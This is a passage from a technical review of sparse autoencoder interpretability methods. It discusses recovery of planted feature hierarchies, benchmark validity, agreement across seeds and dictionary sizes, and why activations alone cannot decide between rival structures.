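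This matters for hierarchies because specific concepts are rarer than the general ones that contain them. If an SAE misses rare features, the lowest levels of a hierarchy will disappear first, and the network's organisation will look shallower than it is.

### The diffuse outcome

In theory, a sparsity penalty should wrongly merge two features into a joint atom when one occurs only with the other, like the one halfway between "dog" and "labrador". Plascencia's *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* tested whether training does this. Plascencia built data from 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In a nested pair, the child could be present only if its parent was. Plascencia varied the share of nested pairs from none to all.

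The main experiment used 200 standard SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, 20 for each of ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. An SAE counted as recovering all the features if each feature had its own atom, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. An atom counted as a merge if it was very close to a mixture of two features and clearly different from both.

None of the 200 SAEs fully recovered the features or merged any of them, an outcome Plascencia calls diffuse. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but only 0.42% of the features had an atom of their own. The cosine similarity between a typical feature and its closest atom was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.34 for random atoms. The codes were also 10 to 28 times too dense. Without nesting, for example, about 123 of 256 latents were active at a time,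 although only 8 features were present on average.

Training one group of SAEs for twice as long barely changed the result. Plascencia also used the usual method of training on small random batches for all 165 combinations in the original plan, and these 3,300 additional SAEs again produced no full recoveries and no merges. Strengthening the penalty brought the atoms closer to the true features up to λ = 0.003, but they were further away at 0.01.

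The theory is correct for the case it describes, which is the best possible dictionary for two features, with the best possible code for every activation. These SAEs had to handle 256 features with a one-pass encoder. In 64 dimensions, the code with the lowest L1 penalty never needs more than 64 atoms, but the SAEs with 256 latents used between 75 and 123 on average. The encoder was evidently not finding the codes that the theory assumes, though Plascencia leaves open how much of the result this explains. Absorption does occur in SAEs trained on Gemma, so the diffuse outcome is not universal. Still, the result means that a calculation of the best dictionary is a hypothesis about trained SAEs that needs to be tested.

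One way to find out why an SAE misses the true features is to initialise it with those features and then train it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) does this with a Matryoshka SAE on four features, a parent and three children. If training moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary, a different dictionary has a lower loss. If the SAE stays, the correct dictionary is at least stable, and the difficulty is reaching it from a random start.

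### How matching pursuit fits noise

On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. They deliberately used fewer latents than there were features, because they expect this to be true of SAEs for language models too. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of up to 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Ordinary classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better.

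MP-SAE, which selects atoms one at a time by matching pursuit, explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. To find out why, the researchers reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. MP-SAE's explained variance rose as its MCC and F1 fell, whereas explained variance fell for every other design.

A large dictionary will contain some atom that resembles any given vector by chance, and the resemblance is closer in fewer dimensions. The best of 4,096 random atoms captures about 5% of a random vector's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. In this test, matching pursuit searches for the best atom 25 times per activation. When there are many atoms relative to the number of dimensions, it can reduce the error considerably using atoms unrelated to the features present.

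In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, the same design had recovered a planted hierarchy of 20 concepts exactly. Both data sets contain trees, so the difference in results probably comes from the number of features and how much they overlap. Success on a small planted tree is therefore weak evidence that a method will work even on larger planted trees.

### Testing the benchmarks

Researchers can also use data with known features to test the scores they use on real models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, then added three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one, whose atoms and strengths were the true values. A good benchmark should rank these SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC does.

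The test covered probing with a few latents and the two benchmarks that delete latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents most important to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers are affected less. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes latents to stop a classifier relying on a misleading cue. As a negative control, Chanin also ran probing and TPP on features too rare for the SAEs to have learned. The table gives rank correlations with MCC.

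| Benchmark | Features the SAEs could learn | Features too rare to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Probing, 4 latents | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.65 | Not tested |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | −0.64 | Not tested |

Probing behaves as it should, with a high correlation in the middle column and a low one in the right column. TPP shows the opposite pattern. SCR seems acceptable with 10 deletions, but even then it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation with MCC also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the artificial data, so checking a benchmark on a single data set is not enough.

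Probing with 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can help identify a bad dictionary, but it is hard to tell a fair one from a good one when accuracy is near its maximum for both.

Chanin also shuffled the atoms of an SAE trained on Gemma, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but had another latent's atom. The score on one probing benchmark went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but a causal editing score dropped from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing and interpretability scores therefore can't support a claim about the angles between concepts.

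### When the data share the method's assumptions

All the vector data sets in this section except the manifolds consist of directions that add together, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum requirement because a design that fails when its assumptions are true is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing shows only that a design works when its assumptions are true, and whether they are true of a real network is still in question.

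The problem is worse for methods that look for trees. According to the literature review in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Matryoshka SAEs and MP-SAE first showed their advantages on artificial data that contained a hierarchy. Tests on such data can't measure how often a method reports a tree when there is none.

A theory can have the same problem. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested their formula for when a parent atom replaces its children on data generated from the formula's own model. The predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. But this check compared the losses of the same two dictionaries that the formula compares, so close agreement was almost certain. Training SAEs was a real test because they could have learned something else. They switched near the predicted threshold in 12 of 16 settings.

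SynthSAEBench doesn't supply the missing comparison either. Its hierarchy experiment made the trees deeper but never removed them. The standard data include 5,504 features outside any tree, but these are the rarest. An SAE of the recommended size learns roughly the 4,096 most common features, all of which belong to trees. An experimenter could still count false links between separate trees, or switch the hierarchy off, since the generator lets users change any part of the data.

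### Data with no tree

Literature searches found no study that measures how often a tree-structured SAE reports a tree in data without one, though such a study may exist. The nearest example is the lattice that Zhang, Lin and colleagues built from 12 overlapping clusters, which showed a hierarchy although the labels had none. This example shows that false hierarchies occur, but one data set isn't enough to estimate how often, and the SAE was not tree-structured.

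A proper test would use several kinds of data, because a method might handle one kind of absence and not another.

| Data | How to build it | What a correct method would report |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Keep each feature's frequency from the tree data, but let it occur without its former parent | No links |
| Symmetric pairs | Make two features occur together often, and each of them alone equally often | An association, but no parent |
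| Grid | Choose one of ten languages and one of ten topics independently | Two sets of alternatives, neither above the other |
| Ring | Spread the inputs evenly around a circle | Neighbours, but no parents |

Comparing nested and independent features fairly requires matching their frequencies. In Plascencia's data, nesting a feature also reduced its frequency from 1 in 32 inputs to 1 in 1,024, so comparing the two kinds would partly mean comparing rare features with common ones.

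The grid of ten languages and ten topics is a hard case for a method that must produce a tree. The method can put the languages at the top with ten topics under each, or the topics at the top with ten languages under each. Either tree needs 110 nodes, but 20 features, one for each language and each topic, can describe the same structure. An analyst who saw only the first tree might conclude that the model represents topics as subdivisions of languages.

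*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) fitted SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents to a ring, and each SAE tiled it with separate arcs. The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose the atoms are evenly spaced at an angle δ (in radians), and each point is a sum of the two atoms on either side of it. The reconstruction is perfect, and the average total strength is

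(2 / δ) × tan(δ / 2)

The penalty is 1.27 for 4 atoms, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Each additional atom lowers it a little, so the number of apparent categories depends on how many latents the SAE has available.

A ring can also look like a hierarchy. Suppose a dictionary contains 4 broad latents, each active over half the circle, and 24 narrow ones, each active over an arc of 30°. Every narrow arc lies inside at least one broad arc, so activation coverage is 100%. The nearest broad atom is at most 45° from the narrow one, which gives a score of at least 0.71 on the reconstruction condition from *Tree SAE*, as high as the score for "dog" and "labrador". These broad-narrow pairs would pass both tests, although a ring has no parents or children. Training a tree-structured SAE on data with a planted ring could show whether it would actually learn such a dictionary.

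The number of data sets also matters. If a method reports no tree in 20 independent data sets without one, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If it also finds real trees 95% of the time, its likelihood ratio could be as low as about 7. Getting the upper limit on the false-positive rate below 5% takes 59 data sets with no false trees. Training 20 seeds on the same data doesn't count as testing 20 data sets, because a chance pattern in the data would affect every seed.

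### Networks whose parts are known

In artificial data, the experimenter decides how often features occur and how they combine, whereas a real network learns both and also uses its features to compute. Some researchers therefore train networks whose internal parts they can read directly.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each layer contains a block of 8,192 neurons, of which only the 8 most active can contribute to the block's output. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, so the output is always a sum of at most 8 known vectors, which is exactly the structure an SAE assumes. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, scoring 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

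The researchers gave an SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity and trained it on the output of the third layer's block. They also trained a transcoder, which has a similar design but predicts the block's output from its input.

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Average cosine with the closest learned vector |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

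Random directions would score about 0.24 in the last column, so the SAE did better than chance, but most of its atoms were far from the network's own vectors. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. The SAE is given only the sum and can build it from directions other than the network's own, while the transcoder also has to predict from the input which vectors the network will use. A test on artificial vectors could not have revealed this difference, because there would be no computation for a transcoder to imitate.

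The test also has limits. It used closest-atom matching, which can count an atom more than once. The known vectors are units of computation, but the model may represent some concepts with several neurons. Nobody planted a hierarchy or any other relation among the neurons, so the model can't be used to check whether a method reports relations correctly.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) planted a relation in training data, though the analysis did not use a dictionary. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and a 5% chance of switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model on the text alone. A control model learned from text made with the same eight directions, but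 each direction could switch to any of the other seven, so the data had no ring.

Averaging the new model's activations for each of the eight states and plotting the first two principal components produced a ring in the correct order. Much of that ring was an artefact, because activations just after a change still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and these traces pull each average towards its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change in each document, the ring disappeared from the plot.

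Jerpelea then searched for any plane in which the eight averages formed a circle in the planted order. The best one accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states around a ring, the planted order fitted best, whereas in the control model it ranked near the middle. This is good evidence of a learned ring, although it comes from one training run, and Jerpelea chose the second analysis after the first had failed. Without the control, whose training data had no ring, Jerpelea could not have shown that the circle came from the training data, because a search for circles will always find one.

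A method can recover the known structure of the training data from a network that hasn't learned it. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by four hidden states and tried to recover the rules for moving between states from the activations. When the states were easy to infer from the visible symbols, the error was 0.114 for trained networks and 0.120 for untrained ones, compared with 0.379 for shuffled states, so the recovered structure came from the input. Training made a clear difference only at medium difficulty, where the error was 0.221 for trained networks and 0.271 for untrained ones.

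A network may also add structure that its data lack. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers are biased toward representing the world as separate, independent parts, and tests them on data that no such division can describe exactly. If a network had a similar bias toward trees, it might contain a tree even when its training data did not, and a method that reported one might be right. Artificial vectors are therefore safer for measuring a false-positive rate, because the experimenter can be sure that they contain no tree.

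## Comparing results across seeds, dictionary sizes and methods

Researchers studying a real network compare dictionaries with one another, because they don't have the right answer to check against as they would with artificial data. They train the same SAE from a new seed, change its size or switch to another method, and see which results stay the same. Changing the seed shows how much a result depends on chance in training, but it can't reveal a bias in the method, because the bias produces the same error on every run.

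### Matching latents between runs

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so researchers can't match them across runs by position. Instead, they compute the cosine between every atom in one run and every atom in the other. As in the tests on planted features, they can then pair each latent with its nearest counterpart or find the best one-to-one pairing. The choice often makes little difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules gave almost identical sets of matched latents.

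The threshold for a match makes more difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) ran the one-to-one pairing twice, once on the atoms and once on the encoder's directions. It counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

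Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for TopK SAEs on the same model. Their headline figure, 0.80, is an average cosine between matched atoms, so it isn't comparable with a percentage of shared latents. The share of pairs counted as matches also depends on the threshold. About 92% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.34, and 83% had one above 0.58. The pairs between these two values were poor matches, with explanations that a language model rated 4.1 out of 10 for similarity on average, compared with 8.3 for pairs above 0.58.

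Even 0.7 is loose, since it allows an angle of up to 46°. In the earlier example of absorption, the "labrador" atom (p + c)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with the "dog" atom p, so the rule could match "dog" in one run with "labrador" in another. Two latents can also each match a third while being at right angles to each other.

Comparing when the latents fire is a useful check. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) did this for latents that matched at 0.7 on Pythia-70m. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so mistakes like the one with the labrador were probably uncommon in its data.

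Average cosines need a baseline as well. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained dictionaries with random ones. When compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the random value. A mean shared by the activations can also inflate cosines. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from Pythia-160m and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres, which fell to about 0 after they subtracted the mean activation. Atoms that stay close to the mean will therefore look similar whatever they represent.

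### Which designs agree most

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite. The disagreement may come partly from how each study counts latents that rarely or never fire. Song and colleagues' standard SAE had many rare latents, which lowered its average agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose's finding. In the table below, a stable latent reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, and an unstable latent in at most 5%.

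| SAE design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The most repeatable design is not necessarily the most accurate. In Song and colleagues' small artificial test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, the average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for the standard SAE. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, TopK also recovered planted features far better than the other three designs.

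The TopK rows also show that allowing more active latents lowers agreement. Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop on Pythia-70m. They used three seeds and 8,192 latents, and counted a latent as stable if it matched one in both other runs. 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the latents never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

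All these studies used the same data order in every run, which probably raises agreement. The percentages therefore measure how much the result depends on the starting weights, not on all the randomness in training.

### Unstable latents and recurring subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears across runs. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

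Switching off a set of stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The larger number more than made up for the unstable latents firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

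An unstable latent may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the atoms of unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones. The subspace they occupied in one run also closely fitted the unstable atoms in other runs. But its effective size was about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so knowing the subspace narrows down the features only a little.

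An experiment on artificial data showed how individual atoms can change between runs while the subspace they span stays the same. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of these features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in almost every run. The atoms for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the SAEs recovered the plane itself much more consistently than chance would predict.

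For example, suppose the data lie evenly around a circle centred on the SAE's offset. Three atoms 120° apart can reproduce every point, however the set is rotated. Neither the data nor the sparsity penalty favours one rotation, so two runs may learn different atoms in the same plane. If each atom from one run is more than 46° from every atom from the other, none will match at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

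With eight atoms, the same test gives the opposite answer. The atoms are now 45° apart, so every atom in one run is within 22.5° of an atom in the other, giving a cosine of at least 0.92. All eight count as shared, even though each run still divides the circle at arbitrary places. High agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that a model divides a concept into categories.

Lim and colleagues' main finding is that stability can be predicted from a single run. Their best predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded atoms were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. Crowding alone gave an AUC of 0.82 for separating stable from unstable latents, compared with 0.61 for firing frequency. Six measurements together gave 0.87. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost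 as well on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

The firing patterns make it unlikely that crowded atoms matched only because a dense region always contains some atom close enough, as on the circle. If two runs had divided a circle at arbitrary places, an atom in one run would often overlap about equally with two atoms in the other. Lim and colleagues instead found that an atom had one close match, and that its next-best match was almost uncorrelated with it.

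A crowded, stable latent can still be a product of the sparsity penalty. When an SAE splits "dog" into breeds, the breed atoms all contain part of the "dog" direction, so they lie close together. The penalty would favour the same split on every run. Lim and colleagues' method can avoid the need to train more seeds, but it predicts only the results of training them.

### Changing the dictionary size

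If SAEs found a network's basic units, a large enough dictionary would contain all of them, and a larger one would add nothing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

SAE stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger one. The experiments used eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. If an added latent reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing something. If it increases the error, the stitched SAE represents the same information twice, so stitching replaces the similar latents in the smaller SAE with the new ones.

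"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" sorted latents by cosine similarity because testing every combination would take too long. A latent in the larger GPT-2 dictionary counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. For Gemma the threshold was 0.4, so the two models' counts of novel latents aren't directly comparable. Between the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. On text where one of these latents fired, for the phrase "make sure", the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information entirely, rather than just describing it more coarsely.

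The other latents in the larger dictionaries mostly represented the same information more sparsely. Some were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six latents, using two for each object. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". It then uses only one latent for each object, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Linking latents in smaller dictionaries to those in larger ones would therefore give "blue square" two parents, so the links do not form a tree.

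To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the atoms of another SAE. It used about four of its 2,304 meta-latents to describe each of 49,152 GPT-2 atoms. For example, it broke the atom for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

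The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms. It also has its own sparsity prior, so it would divide each vector in any set into a few parts. But random vectors have no parts in common, so it should explain much less of their variance. The shared parts are probably real properties of the larger dictionary, but they may not be how GPT-2 builds its concepts. For example, an absorbed "labrador" atom also contains the "dog" direction, and a meta-SAE could find that direction because the first SAE's penalty put it there.

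The number of categories in a dictionary depends on its size, so a claim that a concept has five subtypes needs to hold over a range of sizes. Even then, the range may be too narrow to show the next split. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size to suit the task, which is reasonable for detecting or steering a concept but doesn't help determine how many parts the network has.

Dictionary size also affects agreement between seeds, though not always in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 latents lowered the share of unstable latents from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

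### When a prior produces the agreement

Two runs can agree because the data allow only one answer or because the prior always selects the same one. In the earlier example, "dog" is always present and "labrador" is sometimes added. A TopK SAE with k = 2 can reproduce every input using p together with c, (p + c)/√2, or any atom between them. All these dictionaries have zero error, so different seeds may find different ones. An L1 penalty favours p and (p + c)/√2, so runs that reach the lowest loss will agree perfectly, but their "labrador" atom will be (p + c)/√2 instead of c.

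Song and colleagues give conditions under which the data determine a single dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its atoms. Every activation must be a sum of at most k features, different sparse codes must give different activations, the SAE must reconstruct the data perfectly, and the data must be sufficiently varied. The dog example lacks this variety because "labrador" never occurs without "dog".

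The theorem's guarantee also requires a large number of examples, equal to k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features. For Song and colleagues' small test, with 16 features and k = 3, that is 940,800. TopK did well there with 50,000, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. But the theorem can't explain agreement on a real network, because reconstruction there is never perfect.

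Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, raised agreement across seeds by directly adding a prior, in the form of a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. The penalty acted only on the encoder because the atoms had a fixed length. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

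With the penalty, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived at k = 40. The proportion of latents that were shared therefore rose from 2% to 35%, while their number rose only from about 330 to about 600. The starting point was also unusually low. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of atoms had a match above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% at k = 64 on the same model and layer, though with a smaller dictionary and other differences in training.

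Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, which means adding an atom to the network's activations to change what it writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalised SAE. The 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from that SAE, because they had no valid explanation. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%, which is not clearly better than 6.3%.

Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that they did not run the obvious control, an SAE with about 1,700 latents and no weight penalty. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. If the control agreed just as well across seeds, the penalty would have improved agreement almost entirely by reducing the dictionary size.

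We need evidence from outside the comparison of seeds to show that the agreed latents are also truer, and planted features are the most direct source. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained seven methods on 16 artificial data sets and compared agreement between seeds with recovery of the planted features. The correlation was 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for strengths, so low agreement was a good warning of poor recovery.

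However, the planted features in those tests occurred independently of one another, so none were nested and absorption could not occur. The tests therefore left out the condition in which a sparsity penalty makes runs agree on a wrong answer. Agreement between runs can also understate how well an SAE recovers the true features. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many latents as there were features, its average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because different runs could use different latents for the same feature.

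A better test of the weight penalty would use data with planted, nested features and check whether the penalty moves atoms towards the true directions or only towards one another. The same test would also suit Choi and colleagues' own method, which replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best code for each input. That method recovered the planted features almost perfectly and raised agreement on real networks, but it still uses an L1 penalty to choose which latents are active.

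In another check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same TopK SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had convincing explanations. The SAE's prior was the same in both cases, so the agreement on the trained network must depend partly on what GPT-2 had learned. Running this control with and without the weight penalty would show whether the penalty can produce agreement when the network has learned nothing.

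### Ranking the comparisons

The table lists comparisons from the least to the most informative.

| What changes | What agreement suggests | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order of the data | The order has little effect | The runs began with the same dictionary |
| The seed | The result is not an accident of one run | Any bias in the method |
| The dictionary size or L0 | The result does not depend on one setting | A bias present at every setting |
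| The design, with a similar prior | Details of the encoder do not explain the result | The prior the designs have in common |
| The assumptions, so that they conflict | Neither method's prior explains the result | A cause outside both, such as the choice of text |

Likelihood ratios show why agreement between methods can be stronger evidence than agreement between seeds. Suppose a method has a bias, unrelated to the seed, that makes it report a tree for 80% of networks that lack one. Once it has reported a tree for a network, it will almost certainly report one again with a new seed, whether or not the tree is real, so the second report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. H-SAE's stable but meaningless hierarchy is an example. Suppose a second method reports a tree for 95% of networks that have one and 20% of those that don't, and its errors are independent of the first method's. Its report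 would multiply the odds of a tree by 4.75.

Disagreement between methods can be just as useful. An L1 crosscoder found latents that seemed unique to a chat model. A BatchTopK crosscoder found few such latents, which helped show that most of the ones from the L1 crosscoder were errors.

Archetypal SAEs lost their reported stability advantage in a stricter comparison. Fel and colleagues (2025) required every atom to lie within or close to the region spanned by a set of cluster centres from the data, and reported that this made dictionaries more stable. Brzozowski and Chung point out that every archetypal run started with the same centres as its atoms. On image data, the average distance between matched atoms (one minus their cosine) was 0.433 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts and 0.243 for archetypal ones. The archetypal runs started at a distance of zero, so training moved them apart.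 Ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the same centres ended at 0.068.

Archetypal SAEs for Pythia-160m were then trained from different starting dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen from 0.88 to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. These tests cover only one class of images and one layer of a language model, so the constraint might help elsewhere. But the original comparison could not have shown that it did. A similar problem affects an earlier report that latents match well across the layers of Gemma 2. The developers of the SAEs used in that report told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed.

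The circle of weekdays has held up much better. Leask and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found a group of GPT-2 SAE latents that reconstructed the weekdays as a cycle. The SAE's prior works against this result, and Bhalla and colleagues found their weekday circle in Llama without a dictionary. Both models may have learned a circle because of the order of the days in ordinary text, but Bhalla and colleagues' intervention showed that the circle also affects Llama's answers.

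## Comparing rival structures on the same activations

Hierarchical SAEs assume the tree structure they report, but every method assumes something, and an ordinary SAE's assumptions of sparsity and independence are no more neutral. Still, a reported tree isn't evidence that the activations have that structure. Because every method makes assumptions, an analyst should fit several structures to the same activations and see which describes them best.

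### Why the activations alone cannot decide

Suppose a dictionary D with codes z reproduces every activation, and let Q be any invertible matrix. Then

x = Dz = (DQ)(Q⁻¹z)

so the dictionary DQ with codes Q⁻¹z reproduces the activations equally well. Absorption is an example. If the atoms are p ("dog") and c (what the network adds for "labrador"), and Q has the rows (1, 0.71) and (0, 0.71), the atoms of DQ are p and the absorbed atom (p + c)/√2. Most choices of Q produce negative strengths or many active latents, so an SAE's assumptions exclude them, but they don't exclude this one.

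Assuming that the parts are independent isn't always enough either. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to give each factor behind an image, such as an object's colour or position, its own coordinate. They prove that any set of independent factors can be remixed in infinitely many ways that make every coordinate depend on every factor but leave the distribution exactly the same. For example, if two factors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, so are their sum and difference, each divided by √2. A decoder that undoes the remixing produces the same images, so unlabelled images can't show which version is correct.

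The theorem allows decoders of any form. If the decoder is linear, as in an SAE, a method can recover independent non-Gaussian factors, a result Locatello and colleagues trace to Comon (1994). The theorem therefore doesn't rule out dictionary learning, but it shows that success depends on assumptions about the method and on whether the data satisfy them.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, using six methods on seven image data sets. In these models, the encoder outputs a range of likely values for each latent, and the loss penalises departures from a chosen prior. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. The penalties did make values sampled from the encoder's ranges nearly uncorrelated, as the prior specified. But researchers normally use the average of each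 range, and with most methods these averages became more correlated as the penalty got stronger.

Methods that intervene on the network also depend on assumptions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher learns a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, replaces one variable with its value from another input, and maps the result back. If the algorithm describes the network, the network's output should change as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map can take any invertible form, it can align any algorithm for a task with almost any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that every layer retains all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output.

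Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear map, the predictions were 100% accurate even for Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training. The nonlinear map did badly when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. Agreement with an algorithm is therefore more informative if the map is simple and the test uses new cases. They know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be.

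### Four concepts that do not form a tree

A method can return a tree that the data contradict. Suppose a network represents a mouse, an elephant, a daisy and an oak by two attributes, kingdom (animal or plant) and size (small or large). The squared distance between two concepts is 1 if they differ in one attribute and 2 if they differ in both.

| | Elephant | Daisy | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 2 |
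| Elephant | | 2 | 1 |
| Daisy | | | 1 |

Hierarchical clustering repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Here four pairs tie at a distance of 1. If the software merges the mouse and the elephant first, it merges the daisy and the oak next, then joins the two groups at an average distance of 1.5. This produces a sensible-looking tree that separates animals from plants. If the software breaks the tie by merging the mouse and the daisy, the tree separates small things from large ones instead. No tree fits these distances, but neither output indicates this.

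The four-point condition does reveal this. There are three ways to divide four items into two pairs, and for each one the analyst adds the distances within the two pairs:

mouse–elephant + daisy–oak = 1 + 1 = 2

mouse–daisy + elephant–oak = 1 + 1 = 2

mouse–oak + elephant–daisy = 2 + 2 = 4

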